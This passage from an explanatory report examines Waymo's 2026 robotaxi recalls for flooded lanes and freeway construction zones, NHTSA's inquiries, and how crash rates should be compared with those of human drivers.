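The next two recalls came in May and June 2026. The May recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads, a car that detected a flooded lane might slow down without stopping. By 20 April, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while still working on a permanent remedy.

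The second concerned freeway construction zones. The Washington Times (2026), citing Waymo's filing, reports that cars in the Phoenix area drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, and that seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure on 18 May. Waymo had restricted freeway driving after the April cases until it could introduce some precautions, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall its cars, 3,871 by NHTSA's count.

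These 13 events happened on only three days. Cars with identical software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, so a fault in one car may recur in every car that follows. A thousand safe trips through one well-marked construction zone therefore provide much less information than one trip through each of a thousand different zones.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars entered the zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the zone, or both. If a car swerved into a closed lane to avoid one hazard, that maneuver exposed it to another. Similarly, in the school-bus fault, a rule meant to keep cars out of the way of buses sent them past children. Engineers have to decide which rule takes priority in such cases, and a more realistic simulator helps only if someone tests the situations in which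 the rules conflict.

On 16 June, Waymo began installing software that detects construction zones and avoids entering them, and its cars returned to the freeways on 25 June, according to a copy of the regulator's summary, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*. In November, California ordered the cars off its freeways after encounters with construction zones. If the cars were running the June software during those encounters, the remedy was incomplete. Regulators would need the software version and sensor records from each encounter to know whether the old fault remained or there was a new one.

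In 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school during drop-off hours, and the company reported minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was careful enough for a place with so many young pedestrians, including whether it kept to the speed limit. Investigators will want to know when the child became visible and whether a slower car could have stopped. If a child steps out 10 metres ahead, a car with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds that brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop in time from about 31 km/h but not from 40 km/h.

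The table lists evidence that would help to separate a reality gap from other causes in each case.

| Failure | Would suggest a reality gap | Would suggest another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Car passes a stopped school bus | The same software waits in a simulated copy of the encounter | It drives on in the copy too, so testers missed the situation or did not count it as a failure |
| Car enters a construction zone | The software recognizes simulated cones and signs but misses real ones in the same layout | It misses both, or recognizes both and drives on to avoid another hazard |
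| Car slows for a flood but does not stop | The software judges the depth of simulated water correctly and of real water wrongly | It judges both correctly but has no rule that makes it stop |
| Car strikes a child near a school | The car brakes later or less hard than its simulated copy does | Both respond alike, but the permitted speed was too high to stop in time |

The company alone has most of these records, but the regulator can demand them. In December 2025 NHTSA sent Waymo a formal request about school buses, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to find out how widespread the problem was. Even with the records, a replay is limited, because once the simulated car departs from what the real one did, the simulated reactions of the people around it are guesses.

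### Crash rates and what they leave out

Recalls list failures but not the trips without them, so a fair judgement also requires a rate. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that, when Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even a sixfold reduction would be a large benefit. However, the figure comes from the company, and the ratio alone doesn't show how many crashes there were or which drivers Waymo used for comparison.

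How safe a driverless car looks can depend heavily on which human drivers it is compared with. The two human benchmarks that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite, 829,000 km and 24,800 km per crash, differ by a factor of 33. Part of the difference comes from the roads, since San Francisco's streets are more crowded than the national average. Part may also come from unreported crashes, because drivers don't report every minor bump to the police. A driverless car with one crash per 200,000 km would crash about four times as often as the first benchmark and about one-eighth as often as the second. For a fair comparison, researchers have to match the city, type of road and severity of the crash, and use the same reporting rules for human drivers and driverless cars.

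Restrictions on when and where driverless cars operate also complicate the comparison with human drivers. When Waymo withdraws its cars before a storm, human drivers stay on the road and have storm-related accidents. Including those hours in the human average makes the driverless cars look better than their driving alone justifies. Keeping the cars off freeways can make them look worse on pedestrian crashes, because the human average includes many freeway miles, where people rarely walk. The cars' safety is still real for passengers and pedestrians, but the crash rate measures the service with its restrictions and can't show how safe the driving policy would be without them.

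Even a large fleet has limited evidence about its death rate. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so by the 3/n rule a fleet would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was no higher. Miles driven before a major software release count only partly as evidence about the new version. The August 2025 update introduced a fault that earlier driving could not have revealed, and averaging the crash rate over several years would have hidden the fault among the results of older versions.

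Cars with a low crash rate can still have other serious faults. Waymo says the school-bus violations covered by its December 2025 recall caused no collisions, so they did not add to its crash rate, although a child could have stepped out in front of any of those cars. The cars that held up an ambulance and fire crews during that month's power cut did not add to the crash rate either.
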